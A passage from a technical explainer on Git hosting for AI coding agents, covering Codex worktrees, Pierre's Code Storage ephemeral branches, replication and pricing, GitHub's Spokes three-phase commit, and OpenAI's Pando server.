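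### Could GitHub simply add the same interface?

While Code Storage was still in private testing, a skeptic in the same discussion predicted that most services for agents would disappear once established products for people added interfaces for agents. The skeptic also thought that a Git service's customers would eventually ask for pull requests, automated builds, release tools and public repositories, and that a service that built them all would end up copying GitHub.

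Thornton replied that Pierre was selling a different kind of product. It sold storage directly to companies whose platforms generate a lot of code, and those companies' users wouldn't know that Pierre existed. This is a good answer to the second problem. Lovable has its own screens and doesn't need GitHub's, so Pierre can leave them out indefinitely. It is a weaker answer to the first, because being headless doesn't stop a larger company from offering the same calls.

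Cloudflare, a larger company, has since done so, although it wasn't a host built for people. Its Git service, Artifacts, also lets programs create repositories, make commits, compare versions and search files, and Cloudflare advertises it for tens of millions of repositories. Cloudflare sells infrastructure to other companies, as Pierre does, so Thornton's distinction between Pierre and GitHub doesn't apply to this competitor.

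## How can several agents work on one repository at once?

Suppose a programmer has the bakery's website in a folder on her laptop and asks two agents to work in it at the same time. The first reads `order.html` and starts rewriting the order form. The second corrects a price in the same file and saves it. The first agent then saves its version, which is based on the older text, and overwrites the correction. Git can't restore the correction because nobody had committed it.

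Agents can also interfere with each other when they edit different files. If one runs the tests while another is halfway through an edit, the tests may fail, and the first agent may try to repair code that it didn't break. If it then commits everything in the folder, the commit will include the unfinished edit. In *Codex CLI, 2 September 2026*, a blog post on changes to Codex's command-line program, Vaughan (2026) adds that one session can disrupt another's index, the list of changes Git will put in the next commit.

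OpenAI's *Codex Manual* advises users who run several sessions at once not to let two of them modify the same files. That advice is hard to follow when the user doesn't know which files a task will involve. Giving each agent its own folder is easier.

### Worktrees in Codex

Git worktrees provide such folders without duplicating the history the way separate clones do. Each worktree has its own copy of the project's current files but shares the original repository's objects and refs, so a commit made in one worktree is immediately available in the others. Git has had worktrees since 2015, but GitHub's *What are git worktrees, and why should I use them?* says they became popular only recently. Coding agents are probably a large part of the reason.

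A user can run a Codex chat in the current project folder, in a worktree or in the cloud. The first two options run on the user's own computer. Codex's scheduled automations use background worktrees whenever the project is in Git. In the desktop app for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every new session automatically gets a worktree.

To start a worktree in the Codex app, the user picks a branch and types a request. Codex creates a folder with the files from the branch's latest commit, and adds her uncommitted changes if she picked the branch she was working on. The folder starts in a state called "detached HEAD", which means it is tied to a commit rather than a branch, so the agent's commits don't change any branch. This lets Codex start many worktrees from `main` without creating a branch for each one. If the user likes the result, she can click a button to create a branch in the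 worktree, then push it and open a pull request.

The detached state also avoids Git's restriction that only one worktree can have a given branch checked out. If two folders were both on `main`, a commit in one would move `main` while the other folder still held the older files. The next commit from the second folder could then undo the first commit's changes.

Because of this restriction, the user can't check out the agent's branch in her usual folder to try its work while the worktree has that branch checked out. Codex's Handoff feature moves the conversation and the code between the two folders. It leaves behind files that the project tells Git to ignore, which often include installed packages and private settings. New worktrees may lack these files too, so users can write a setup script that Codex runs in each one. According to *Codex Thread Handoff* (Vaughan, 2026), users have also been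 able to move a running session, with its uncommitted changes, to another machine since June 2026.

Worktrees share the repository's history, but each has its own copy of the files. If a project takes up 2 gigabytes with its packages installed, 15 worktrees will take up about 30 gigabytes. By default, Codex keeps the 15 most recent worktrees that it manages and deletes older ones, unless a session is still running or the user has pinned the conversation. Before deleting a worktree, Codex saves a snapshot so the user can restore the work when they reopen the conversation.

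The command-line program got this kind of management later. According to Vaughan, users who wanted isolated worktrees for parallel sessions had to script them by hand until September 2026. Their scripts also had to block settings inherited from the original repository, such as a variable that could direct an agent's Git commands back to the original folder. OpenAI's new code does this automatically and cleans up if it fails partway.

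All of these worktrees have to be on one machine. Agents in separate cloud sandboxes don't share a disk, so they have to exchange work through a server.

### How ephemeral branches work

With any Git host, each agent can clone the repository and push to its own branch. But an app builder that runs three attempts at each of 1,000 daily requests will create 3,000 branches a day, most of which nobody will look at again. If the repositories are linked to GitHub, the branches will appear there too.

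Pierre introduced ephemeral branches on 28 October 2025, two weeks after it announced Code Storage. Solomon (2025), in *Ephemeral Branches*, describes them as disposable branches for "LLM driven workflows", meaning work that language models carry out. They are ordinary Git branches, but Code Storage keeps their refs in a separate namespace, a set of names that can't collide with the normal ones. Code Storage's *Ref Policies* gives the full form of the stored names. For a branch called `order-form`, the two possibilities would be:

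```text
refs/heads/order-form                             (normal)
refs/namespaces/ephemeral/refs/heads/order-form   (ephemeral)
```

A repository can contain both at once, pointing to different commits.

An agent reaches the ephemeral set through a second address, which has `+ephemeral` before the final `.git`:

```bash
git remote add ephemeral https://t:JWT@app-builder.code.storage/bakery-site+ephemeral.git
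git push ephemeral order-form
```

This looks like any other Git server to the agent, which uses the same commands as before. A program that uses Pierre's library adds `ephemeral=True` to its calls instead. It can start an ephemeral branch from a normal branch or, with a further setting, from another ephemeral branch, so an agent can try a variation on an unfinished attempt.

Both sets of refs use the same underlying objects, so creating an ephemeral branch, like creating a normal one, copies no files. Because the objects are shared, the separation does not keep code secret. In Code Storage's *Resume Sandbox Work*, a new sandbox fetches a commit from an ephemeral branch through the repository's normal address, using the commit's full 40-character ID. Anyone who can read the repository and knows that ID can presumably do the same.

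Code Storage doesn't copy ephemeral branches to GitHub, but in repositories linked through Pierre's GitHub app, large files that an agent uploads with Git LFS through the ephemeral address still go there, according to Code Storage's *Store Session State*. As mentioned earlier, GitHub can also miss a promoted branch's large files, so customers with linked repositories would do best to keep such files off ephemeral branches.

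At first, a program could read files on an ephemeral branch, but some of the library's other read calls worked only on normal branches. On 11 May 2026, Pierre extended branch lists, commit history and search to ephemeral branches (Pia, 2026, *Ephemeral Branch Reads*). An agent can now find its earlier attempts and search them without cloning the repository. The calls still read normal branches by default, so if a program leaves out `ephemeral=True` and a normal branch has the same name, it will read the wrong version without an error.

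Promotion turns an ephemeral branch into a normal one. A single library call does this and can also rename the branch. Code Storage's *Ephemeral Branches* shows how to do the same in Git, by fetching the branch from the ephemeral address and pushing it to the normal one. In both cases the new branch points to the commit the agent made. Promotion leaves `main` unchanged, and merging the branch is a separate step.

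### Three attempts at the same fix

Suppose the bakery's order form sometimes sends an order twice, and the app builder has three agents try to fix it. The procedure comes from Code Storage's *Run Parallel Attempts*, which uses four agents.

The builder's server first looks up the ID of the latest commit on `main`, here called S, and creates three ephemeral branches that point to it. The server uses the ID rather than the name `main` because if someone changed `main` while the sandboxes were starting, the agents would begin from different versions of the site and their results would be harder to compare.

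Each sandbox gets one branch and its own access token, which the builder can restrict to that branch. The agents work, then push commits A, B and C. The server then requests the diff between S and the latest commit on each branch, which shows everything the agent changed, even if it made several commits.

Code Storage doesn't run tests, so the builder has to run them, most simply in the sandboxes. Say the first agent disabled the button after one click. Its diff is 3 lines long, but it fails the test in which a customer reloads the page. The second gave every order a number so the shop can ignore repeats. Its diff is 30 lines long and passes every test. The third also passes, but it rewrote the whole page in 400 lines. The builder picks the second, promotes it under the name `order-fix`, merges it and deletes the three ephemeral branches.

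| Step | `main` | `fix/1` (ephemeral) | `fix/2` (ephemeral) | `fix/3` (ephemeral) | `order-fix` (normal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the starting commit | S | none | none | none | none |
| Create the branches | S | S | S | S | none |
| Agents push | S | A | B | C | none |
| Promote the second attempt | S | A | B | C | B |
| Merge it into `main` | B | A | B | C | B |
| Delete the ephemeral branches | B | none | none | none | B |

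The merge is a fast-forward because nobody changed `main` in the meantime. After the last step no ref leads to A or C, so Git may delete them. A builder that wants to study failed attempts later has to keep their branches.

The table applies when the builder promotes the branch with Git commands, which leave the ephemeral ref in place. The library's promotion call may remove the ref. In Code Storage's example, the program deletes only the losing branches after that call, so a program that creates many branches should check for leftovers.

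Codex has a similar option for its cloud tasks. If a user adds `--attempts 3` to a command, Codex produces three solutions to the same request. OpenAI says the maximum is four. Extra attempts use more computing time, and they help only if the results differ and the user has a good way to choose between them.

### Saving a session and resuming it elsewhere

An ephemeral branch can also protect a single agent's work from the loss of its sandbox. In the pattern that Code Storage recommends, each session gets one ephemeral branch, and the agent's program makes a commit whenever it reaches a state worth keeping. With Pierre's Python library, saving a state would look like this:

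```python
saved = await (
    repo.create_commit(
        target_branch="sessions/41",
        ephemeral=True,
        expected_head_sha=last_sha,
        commit_message="Save session state",
        author={"name": "Site agent", "email": "agent@example.com"},
    )
    .add_file_from_string("order.html", order_page)
    .add_file_from_string(".agent/task.json", task_state)
    .send()
)
```

The first file is part of the website, and the second records the agent's progress on its task. The program sends only files that have changed. The builder's server then stores the new commit's ID in its own database, along with the repository and branch names.

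Other programs can use that ID as a pointer. If a second agent needs to check the order form, the server can send it the repository's name, the commit ID and the path `order.html` instead of the file itself. The contents of a commit never change, so the second agent sees exactly the intended version even if the first has since made more changes. The pointer works only while some ref leads to the commit, so the server should keep the session's branch until nobody needs the commit.

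When a sandbox stops, the server starts another and gives it the last saved commit. If the new sandbox only needs the files, it can download them as an archive. If it has to make commits with Git, it clones the repository, fetches the saved commit by its ID and creates a local branch there. Code Storage's *Sandboxes* suggests switching between sandbox providers such as E2B and Daytona when one has an outage, which is possible because the code is stored outside both.

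The new sandbox gets only what the old one had saved. Edits since the last commit are lost, and so are running programs and any installed packages that weren't in the repository. The agent's conversation survives only if the program saved it as a file or kept it elsewhere.

A harder problem arises when the old sandbox is still running. Suppose it saves state 5 and then loses its network connection. The server treats it as stopped and starts a replacement from state 5. The replacement saves state 6. The old sandbox then reconnects and tries to save its own next state, also built on state 5. Without a safeguard, its older files could overwrite the replacement's work.

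The `expected_head_sha` setting, which the app builder used earlier when changing the bakery's hours, prevents this. Both sandboxes send the ID of state 5 with their next save. By the time the old sandbox reconnects, the branch points to state 6, so the old sandbox's save fails with the reason `precondition_failed`.

But the check accepts the first sandbox to save, whether or not it should own the session. If the old sandbox reconnects and saves before the replacement has saved anything, the replacement's save fails. Pierre therefore advises customers to record which sandbox owns each session, to stop the old sandbox, and not to retry a failed save until the server has assigned a new owner.

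Sandboxes that push with Git need a different safeguard. A Git server normally rejects a push that would drop other people's commits, but a user can override this with a "force push". Code Storage can block force pushes with the `no-force-push` rule. The rule is set on an access token, not on the repository, so the builder has to include it in the old sandbox's token from the start. Pierre also recommends short-lived tokens and a new address for each replacement.

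A save can fail even if no other sandbox saved first. According to Code Storage's *Agent Memory*, a save whose files are identical to the current ones also returns `precondition_failed`, which a program can treat as success. If a request times out, the save may still have gone through, so the program should read the branch's latest commit and apply its change to those files instead of resending the request.

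### What separate branches don't prevent

Separate branches postpone conflicts until someone merges the work. In the replay studies described earlier, about a fifth of the pairs from the same agent conflicted. Conflicts hardly matter with three attempts at one task, because the builder keeps only one. They matter more when three agents do different tasks and the builder wants all the results.

For that case, Code Storage recommends checking each merge before making it. The check lists any conflicting files, and the customer's program has to resolve the conflicts. If there are no conflicts, the program requests the merge on the condition that `main` still points to the commit it checked. If another agent's work has reached `main` since the check, the merge fails and the program has to check again. When many agents finish at about the same time, each successful merge forces the others to repeat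 the check, so a busy project may do better to merge one branch at a time from a queue.

A clean merge can also produce a program that runs but gives wrong results, which is harder to notice than the renamed function in the earlier example. Suppose one agent changes the bakery's price list from dollars to cents, to avoid rounding errors, and updates every page that uses it. Another agent, starting from the same commit, adds a page of special offers that displays the listed prices as dollars. Both branches pass their tests. The agents edited different files, so Git merges the branches without a conflict, and the new page lists a $4 loaf at $400.

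The builder could catch this by merging the branches in a sandbox and testing the combined site before it moves `main`. That works only if a test checks the prices on the new page, and neither agent had a reason to write a test that covered the other's change.

Agents in separate folders may also share things that Git doesn't control. Two agents could change the same test database or try to start the website on the same network port. OpenAI mentions a related problem as a reason to use Handoff. Some users can run only one instance of their app, so they have to bring an agent's work back to their main folder to try it.

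## How does Code Storage keep its copies consistent, how fast is it and what does it cost?

Code Storage keeps copies of each repository, called replicas, on several servers so that a single broken disk doesn't destroy a customer's project. This makes consistency harder than it would be with one server, because the servers have to agree on every change. Without that agreement, agents could see the same branch pointing to different commits, and the safeguards against overwriting each other's commits wouldn't work.

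Pierre Computer Company describes its method in one sentence, as three-phase commit with a "spoke-like" architecture based on a quorum. In three-phase commit, several servers agree on an update before any of them makes it final. A quorum is the number of servers that have to agree, here presumably a majority. Spokes is GitHub's system for keeping copies of repositories in sync, and according to Martí, most Git hosts use a variant of it. Martí also points out that three-phase commit has nothing to do with Git, although Pierre calls it Git's own protocol. Git itself can lock a ref on one server, check its current value, and hold the lock until an outside program sends the command to make the change or drop it.

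GitHub has published much more about Spokes than Pierre has about Code Storage. The following details describe Spokes, and Pierre's system may differ.

### One push on three servers

GitHub's Spokes, originally named DGit (*Introducing DGit*, 2016), keeps each repository on three servers. Each copy is an ordinary Git repository on a fast local disk. A command such as `git blame` may have to read thousands of objects one after another, so even a short delay per object would add up.

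Suppose an agent pushes a new version of the bakery's website, which should move `main` from commit S to commit T. A coordinating program receives the push and sends the packfile to all three servers, which don't have to finish storing it at the same time. As in any push, the new commit stays invisible until the ref moves, so only the small ref update at the end needs three-phase commit.

| Step | Message from the coordinator | All three servers work | Server 3 has failed |
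|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The packfile | All three store it | Servers 1 and 2 store it |
| Vote | Can you move `main` from S to T? | All three lock `main` and answer yes | Servers 1 and 2 answer yes, server 3 doesn't answer |
| Pre-commit | The vote passed | All three confirm receipt | Servers 1 and 2 confirm receipt |
| Commit | Move `main` | `main` points to T on all three | `main` points to T on servers 1 and 2 |

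The pre-commit step helps the servers recover from crashes that happen after they have voted. The Paper Trail's *Consensus Protocols* (2008) explains what goes wrong without it. In the older two-phase version, a server makes the change as soon as the order arrives, without confirmation that the others received it. If that server and the coordinator then crash, the remaining servers can't determine whether the push succeeded. With the pre-commit step, they usually can. If any of them received the pre-commit message, the vote passed and they can finish the push. If none did, no server can have moved `main` yet, and they can safely abandon the push.

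Each extra step adds delay. GitHub's *Stretching Spokes* (2017) counts four round trips between the coordinator and the servers, because Spokes also has to take a lock that keeps other pushes out. A round trip across the United States takes 60 to 80 milliseconds, so the messages alone take 240 to 320 milliseconds. GitHub puts the whole update at about a third of a second, which limits a repository with copies on both coasts to about three ref updates a second. Servers in the same region exchange messages far faster. Pierre's incident reports name individual cloud regions, so Pierre may keep all of a repository's copies in one region and avoid most of this delay.

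Code Storage has no pull requests, so it also avoids some work that GitHub has to do for them. Whenever `main` moves, GitHub makes a test merge for every open pull request that targets it and records the results in refs. In some repositories, a single push causes more than a hundred of these ref updates, enough to keep the repository busy for half a minute if GitHub processes them one by one. GitHub now groups the updates and lets users' pushes go first.

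Clones and fetches don't need a vote. Spokes sends each one to any server with an up-to-date copy, so three servers can handle nearly three times as many reads as one. Reads outnumbered writes on GitHub by about 100 to 1 in 2017. But the copies have to match. Martí gives the example of a company that runs its tests on a hundred machines, three of which can't find the commit they are supposed to test. An app builder would have the same problem if it created a commit and a sandbox then requested that commit from an out-of-date server.

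### When a server fails

In the last column of the table, server 3 fails before the vote. The other two servers are a majority, so the push succeeds, perhaps after a short delay while the coordinator waits for server 3 to answer. Spokes then marks server 3's copy as unhealthy and repairs it before using it again for reads or writes. According to GitHub's *Building resilience in Spokes* (2016), a few dozen of the many millions of writes on a typical day ended in a split vote. Usually one server was too busy to answer in time, and it nearly always caught up within a minute or two. If a server is permanently lost, Spokes uses the remaining copies of its repositories to make new ones on other servers.

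If server 2 also fails before the repair, people can still clone the site from server 1, but Spokes rejects every push. An agent would then have to wait to push, even though server 1 has the whole repository. GitHub chose this because a push stored on only one disk could be lost if that disk failed.

The majority rule also settles races between agents. Every write has to lock a majority of the copies, and any two majorities of three servers share at least one server, so two agents can't both move `main` from S at the same time. One gets the lock first, and by the time the other gets it, `main` no longer points to S.

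The system tolerates one more failure for every two copies added. Four copies need a majority of three, so they tolerate only one failure, the same as three copies, while five tolerate two. By 2021 GitHub was writing five copies by default, spread over three data centers, according to a comment by GitHub's Scott Arbeit that Willison (2021) quotes. Pierre doesn't give a standard number for Code Storage, but its price page mentions custom replication counts.

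After every update, Spokes also checks that the copies still match. It computes a fingerprint for each ref together with the commit it points to, and combines all the fingerprints into one checksum with XOR, an operation in which combining the same value twice cancels it out. When a ref moves, Spokes can therefore remove the old fingerprint and add the new one:

```text
new checksum = old checksum XOR hash(ref, old commit) XOR hash(ref, new commit)
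```

In a repository with 100,000 agent branches, this takes two new fingerprints instead of 100,000.

### What happens to idle repositories

Martí, whose employer sells a rival to Code Storage, has two main objections to using Spokes for agents' work. The coordinator must wait for the slowest server at each step, so adding copies to serve a busy monorepo slows its pushes. And a throwaway repository that nobody opens still takes up space on three servers. OpenAI's Git server, Pando, uses an alternative to three-phase commit.

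Code Storage deals with the second problem by moving idle repositories off the fast disks. It keeps a repository in hot storage until seven days pass without anyone using it, then compresses it and archives it in cold storage. If the bakery's owner changes her opening hours in March and next opens the project in June, the repository is in the archive for most of that time. Code Storage has to restore it ("thaw" it, in Pierre Computer Company's documentation) before she can read it, so her first request in June will probably be slower than the next.

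This helps with abandoned repositories, but each new repository still stays in hot storage for its first week, even if an agent needed it for ten minutes. The only exceptions are repositories pushed to the import address.

### How much traffic can it handle?

Pierre sets no limit on total storage, number of repositories or request rate, but a single repository can hold only up to 32 terabytes. It reports seeing more than 500 Git requests a second on one repository and more than 15,000 API calls a second. Pierre also lists "30+" concurrent writes, but doesn't say whether they can all be to one repository. In a system that works like Spokes, 30 agents could upload their packfiles to the same repository at once, but their ref updates would still happen one at a time.

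Although the price plan sets no limits, the servers can run out of capacity. On 7 October 2026, the storage layer in one European region reached its capacity, and some requests to create repositories failed over the next hour and 45 minutes, in some cases only after two minutes. Pierre moved the storage to larger machines and said it would start monitoring capacity so it could act sooner next time.

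The best evidence of the service's scale is the Lovable case study, which Thornton published on 6 August 2026. Lovable's 8 million new repositories a week come to about 13 a second on average. Its peak was 250 a second, 19 times as many, though Thornton doesn't say how long the peak lasted. If Code Storage could create only 13 a second, one minute at the peak rate would leave a backlog of about 14,000 repositories, which would take 18 minutes to clear even if no more requests arrived. A service for app builders therefore has to keep a lot of spare capacity or add it very quickly.

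The study gives peak operations as 15,000 a second and also as "90,000+" with no unit of time. The figures contradict each other if the second is also per second, but both could be true if it covers six seconds or more. The lower figure is safer to use because it matches the rate on Pierre's main page.

### How fast is it?

Thornton also reports a "230% improvement" in Lovable's median fetch latency, the time that a typical fetch takes. Latency can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure probably means that speed rose by 230%, to 3.3 times what it was. That would cut the fetch time by about 70%. On the same reading, the 160% improvement for pushes would mean that they took about 62% less time. Deutscher also gives the 230% figure but cites the case study for it, so this isn't independent confirmation.

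Both percentages compare Code Storage with the system Lovable used before, so they don't show how fast it is. Fetches could have gone from 1,000 milliseconds to 300 or from 30 to 9, and a user would notice only the first change. Thornton doesn't name the earlier system, and a poor one would make any replacement look good. A median also doesn't show how slow the slowest half of the fetches were, and those are the most likely to frustrate a user waiting for a preview.

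When Pierre launched the service in October 2025, it claimed that reads and writes were about 60 times faster than in "similar S3/R2 based solutions", which use object storage from Amazon or Cloudflare. Pierre didn't describe a test, but a large gap is plausible for some designs because Git reads a branch's history one commit at a time. Following 1,000 commits takes 10 seconds if each read takes 10 milliseconds over a network, but 0.1 seconds if each takes 0.1 milliseconds from a local disk.

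That argument applies only to systems that fetch each object separately. Martí's system at Cursor stores its permanent record in S3 but answers requests from ordinary Git repositories on local disks. It needs only a check, which takes under 10 milliseconds on average, to confirm that a copy is current. A 60-fold advantage for Pierre over such a design would be surprising.

Nobody seems to have published an independent speed test of Code Storage. Rickard, in *Clone Is the New Bottleneck for Agents*, timed clones of four repositories from GitHub, GitLab and Corigin, a Git server that Rickard is building, but didn't test Code Storage. Corigin's median clone times for small repositories were 184 to 646 milliseconds, less than the 690 milliseconds that a typical sandbox took to start. The test is public and anyone can repeat it. Another rival, Entire, has released ForgeMark, which measures how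 a Git server handles many simultaneous pushes. Entire's *Introducing Distributed Git Hosting* describes the tool as open source and modeled on fleets of agents. Since Code Storage accepts standard Git pushes over the web, a customer could probably run ForgeMark against it and compare the results with another host's.

### How reliable is it?

Thornton reports that Lovable had 99.99% uptime, which allows about 4 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The study doesn't specify over what period Lovable measured this, or whether a slow or partly failing service counted as up.

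Pingoru's *Is Code Storage down?*, a page that collects notices from Pierre's own status page, lists 12 incidents since April 2026, with a typical length of 35 minutes. A complete outage of that length would use up eight months of the allowance, but the incidents Pingoru describes were partial. In August, for example, pushes to one European region failed intermittently for over an hour, and two days later a software update caused bursts of errors for a few users. Lovable may have escaped most of the incidents, depending on which regions it uses. Pingoru also calculates an uptime of 96.97% for the past 90 days, which is hard to believe because it would mean about 65 hours of downtime, while the incidents on the same page add up to three hours.

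Keeping three copies doesn't protect customers from faulty software, because every server may run the same faulty version. Pingoru's *Code Storage Outage History* lists a May incident in which an update from Pierre broke the call for creating commits in one US region. Service returned about 45 minutes later. The bakery's app builder uses that call for every edit, so it might have been unable to save anything in that region during the outage.

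Code Storage can be down for more than 0.01% of a month and still meet its 99.99% availability target, because Pierre Computer Company's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) excludes downtime from upgrades, emergency repairs and up to two hours of scheduled maintenance a month. The scheduled maintenance alone could take up 0.3% of a month. If availability falls below the target but stays at 97% or more, the customer can claim a credit of 4% of the monthly fee, a range that includes a month with 21 hours of downtime. The agreement also defines availability as being able to help the customer with "the labeling of Customer Data", which Code Storage doesn't do. Pierre probably adapted the text from another company's contract and missed this line.

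### What it costs

In late November 2026, Pierre Computer Company's *Pricing Simulator for Code Storage* listed hot storage at $0.005 per gigabyte per hour and cold storage at $0.0002, one twenty-fifth as much. The hot price includes replication, so customers pay for each gigabyte once, however many standard copies Pierre keeps. Uploads cost $0.06 per gigabyte and downloads $0.15. The cheapest plan has a minimum of $20 a month, which counts toward usage.

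Hourly prices make the totals easy to underestimate. A year has 8,760 hours, so a terabyte in hot storage costs $43,800 a year.

| Storage | Per gigabyte per month | Per terabyte per year |
|---|---|---|
| Code Storage, hot | $3.65 | $43,800 |
| Code Storage, cold | $0.15 | $1,752 |
| Mesa, hot | $0.75 | $9,000 |
| Mesa, cold | $0.05 | $600 |
| Google Cloud, standard object storage | $0.02 | about $240 |

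Mesa also sells Git storage to AI coding platforms. Mesa's *Pricing* (2025) lists the same transfer prices as Pierre's, but hot storage at about a fifth of the price. That list dates from January 2025, and it doesn't show how fast or reliable the service is. The last row comes from Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* and shows the price of storing plain files. A company that chose this would still have to build and run its own Git servers. Pierre says it prices cold storage "at cost", but its price is seven times Google's, so that cost must include more than the space for one copy.

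In Pierre's example, a customer keeps 20 gigabytes in hot storage and 250 in cold storage, and transfers 250 gigabytes in each direction. The monthly bill is $162, including $73 for hot storage, which costs twice as much as the cold storage.

If the bakery's website takes up 10 megabytes, keeping it hot for a year costs 44 cents, and keeping it cold costs less than 2 cents. The total becomes significant only because an app builder has so many customers. Suppose a company creates 8 million repositories a week, as Lovable does, and each takes up 1 megabyte and is never opened after the first day. At list prices, each week's new repositories cost $6,720 for their seven days in hot storage, or about $350,000 over a year. They then cost only $269 a week in the archive, but the archive keeps growing. After 25 weeks, the company pays as much for archived repositories as for new ones, so it would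 benefit from deleting those that its users have abandoned. A customer of Lovable's size has probably negotiated a discount, which Pierre offers on its enterprise plans.

How often a customer reads its repositories can affect the storage bill as much as their size does. Code Storage has to thaw an archived repository before anyone can read it, so a read probably counts as a touch and starts another week at the hot price. A company that clones every repository each night for a backup could therefore keep them all hot and pay 25 times as much for storage as it would if it left the idle ones alone. It could avoid this by copying only the repositories that have changed, which Code Storage's webhooks already report.

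Some programmers in the online discussion with Thornton saw no reason to pay for what GitHub already offers. The prices support this objection for a team with a few large repositories that it uses every day. Such a team gains nothing from cold storage, and its downloads can cost far more than its disk space. The 2.4-gigabyte web framework in Cloudflare's example would cost about $9 a month to keep hot, but the downloads would cost $3,600 if agents' sandboxes cloned all of it 10,000 times a month. Shallow clones would reduce that. The objection is also fair for the programmer who creates a few hundred repositories a day on GitHub without trouble, since the storage may be cheap but moving to a new host takes work. It is much weaker for an app builder with millions of small, mostly idle projects. Such a company would pay little for each project and otherwise need engineers to build and run a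 system like Spokes.

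## How does Pando, OpenAI's own Git server, work?

OpenAI built Pando to handle the growing number of agents using its monorepo at once, whereas Code Storage has to serve millions of small repositories. Aaron Friel, Taylor Blau and Ted Nyman described the server in *Scaling Git at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 2 November, two days before the company announced the Pierre deal. Pando stores ordinary Git objects, and engineers and agents use it through ordinary Git commands. OpenAI changed how the server stores pushes, orders them and sends the results to readers.

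### Why the old system failed

Commits at OpenAI rose about fourteenfold between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, which at a steady rate means doubling every eight months. Agents may commit more often than people do, so finished work may not have grown as much, but a server still has to store and deliver every commit.

The number of fetches also grew. Park's *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's post, explains that an engineer with Codex can have several changes waiting for tests at once, and that each push starts several test jobs, all of which fetch the same commit. For example, if an engineer goes from working on one change at a time to five, and each push starts ten jobs, one round of pushes causes 50 fetches instead of 10. New development environments and research jobs also add clones.

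By late 2025 the system behind the monorepo could not keep up. Fetches and pushes slowed down, pushes and merges failed, and reliability at one point fell below 90%. If that means one operation in ten failed, a change that needed a fetch, a push and a merge had about a 73% chance of completing without an error. Agents can retry a failed push, but each retry adds load to an already overloaded server.

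The old system probably depended at least partly on GitHub. The Information reported in March that GitHub outages had repeatedly interrupted OpenAI's engineers and that the company was building a replacement, according to *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (听雨, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

According to Park, OpenAI decided that the limit lay in how its servers delivered the monorepo, not in Git itself. It wanted the new server to handle pushes to different branches in parallel and let a client download as fast as its network connection allows. Keeping Git meant that people outside OpenAI could use any improvements to the client.

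### What happens during a push

Suppose two agents are working in the monorepo, one on a branch called `login` and the other on `search`. When the first agent pushes, the server first lists its refs so that the agent's Git client can leave out objects the server already has. The packfile the client sends is therefore usually incomplete. It may store a changed file as a delta against an older version that isn't in the pack. The server can supply the missing objects, but another recipient of the same pack may not be able to.

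For example, if the agent had started from another agent's branch, `experiment-7`, and the server listed that branch, the client would leave everything on it out of the pack. A test machine that had only `main` could not use that pack. Nesbitt explains that Pando lists only the main branch when a client pushes a new branch. The client then leaves out only what is on `main`, so the pack works for anyone who already has `main`, which is nearly everyone. A client will sometimes upload objects that Pando has already received through another branch, but this seems to add little data, because the median pack produced this way was smaller than 20 kilobytes.

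Pando puts the pack in object storage and never modifies it. It then records a new version of the ref in a separate distributed database. OpenNET, a Russian open-source news site, reports in *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026) that this database also tracks which commits and objects each pack contains. As with any Git server, the objects have to be available before the ref moves, or a client could learn of a commit and be unable to download it.

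The second agent's push goes through the same steps with a different pack and a different ref, so neither agent waits for the other. They conflict only if both try to move the same ref. Pando then accepts one push, and the other agent has to fetch the new commit before pushing again, as Jessica had to fetch John's.

Most finished work still has to reach `main`, so changes still compete to update that ref. A database can easily record these updates, since even Anthropic's 30,000 merges a day come to only about one every three seconds. It is much harder to fetch the latest `main`, combine it with a change and test the result in the three seconds before somebody else updates `main` again. A busy monorepo therefore needs a merge queue whatever server it uses.

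### Three-phase commit and write-ahead logs

OpenAI considered two established designs before settling on this one. The first was three-phase commit, which GitHub's Spokes and Code Storage use. With it, a company can add servers to handle more fetches, but each new server also has to receive every push. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, had this problem with its own Git servers. Its fetches grew with the number of test jobs, so it added replicas, and keeping them in sync took more and more processor time.

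The second design was a write-ahead log, a list where a system records every change before applying it. The server might record the move of `login` as entry 501 and the move of `search` as entry 502, and each replica would apply the entries in order. A replica that crashes after applying entry 480 can catch up by applying the entries from 481 on. A push also doesn't have to wait for every replica to apply it, as long as the log is safely stored.

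But the log puts all pushes to the repository in a single order, so the push to `search` must come after the push to `login` even though the two are unrelated. Each replica also has to process every entry, including entries for branches that nobody will ever read from it.

| | Three-phase commit | Write-ahead log | Pando |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each push needs | Agreement from a majority of servers | The next place in one log | A new version of one ref |
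| Which pushes wait for each other | All pushes to the repository | All pushes to the repository | Pushes to the same ref |
| Work for each added replica | Store every push and vote on it | Apply every entry in the log | None at the time of a push |
| What a reader of several branches sees | One moment in the repository's history | One moment, perhaps slightly old | Possibly a different moment for each branch |

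The table describes the simplest form of each design. Real servers can reduce the waiting, for example by grouping ref updates, as GitHub does.

OpenAI tested what happens when 1,000 clients push separate commits. This is hard for a server that handles one ref update at a time. If each update takes 10 milliseconds, the last of 1,000 simultaneous pushes would finish after about 10 seconds, and a typical one after about 5. Spokes is limited to three updates a second when it has copies on both American coasts, so the last push would finish after about five and a half minutes. Pando can work on many of these updates at once, until its database or network reaches a limit.

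Separate commits are also the most favorable case for Pando, assuming each client pushes to its own branch. If all 1,000 clients pushed different commits to `main`, Pando would accept one and reject 999, as any other Git server would. That would be a better test of merging, and Pando's way of ordering pushes would help much less with it.

### What two readers may see

Pando gives up the single order, and in return offers causal consistency. This means that no reader sees an update without the updates it depends on, but unrelated updates may appear in different orders. Suppose `login` moves from commit L1 to L2 at noon, and `search` moves from S1 to S2 one second later. A program that reads both branches could find four combinations:

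| `login` | `search` | One order for the repository | Pando |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | S1 | Possible | Possible |
| L2 | S1 | Possible | Possible |
| L1 | S2 | Impossible | Possible |
| L2 | S2 | Possible | Possible |

In the third row, the program sees the later update but not the earlier one. This can't happen with a single order, because every reader sees the updates in the same sequence. In Pando, one reader could see the third row while another sees the second, so they would disagree about which branch moved first.

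Usually nobody would notice, because a machine that tests the `search` branch needs commit S2 with its files and history, and where `login` points doesn't affect the test. Pando still guarantees that S2 is complete. If the second agent had merged L2 into its work before committing, L2 would be one of S2's parents, so anyone who fetched S2 would also receive L2.

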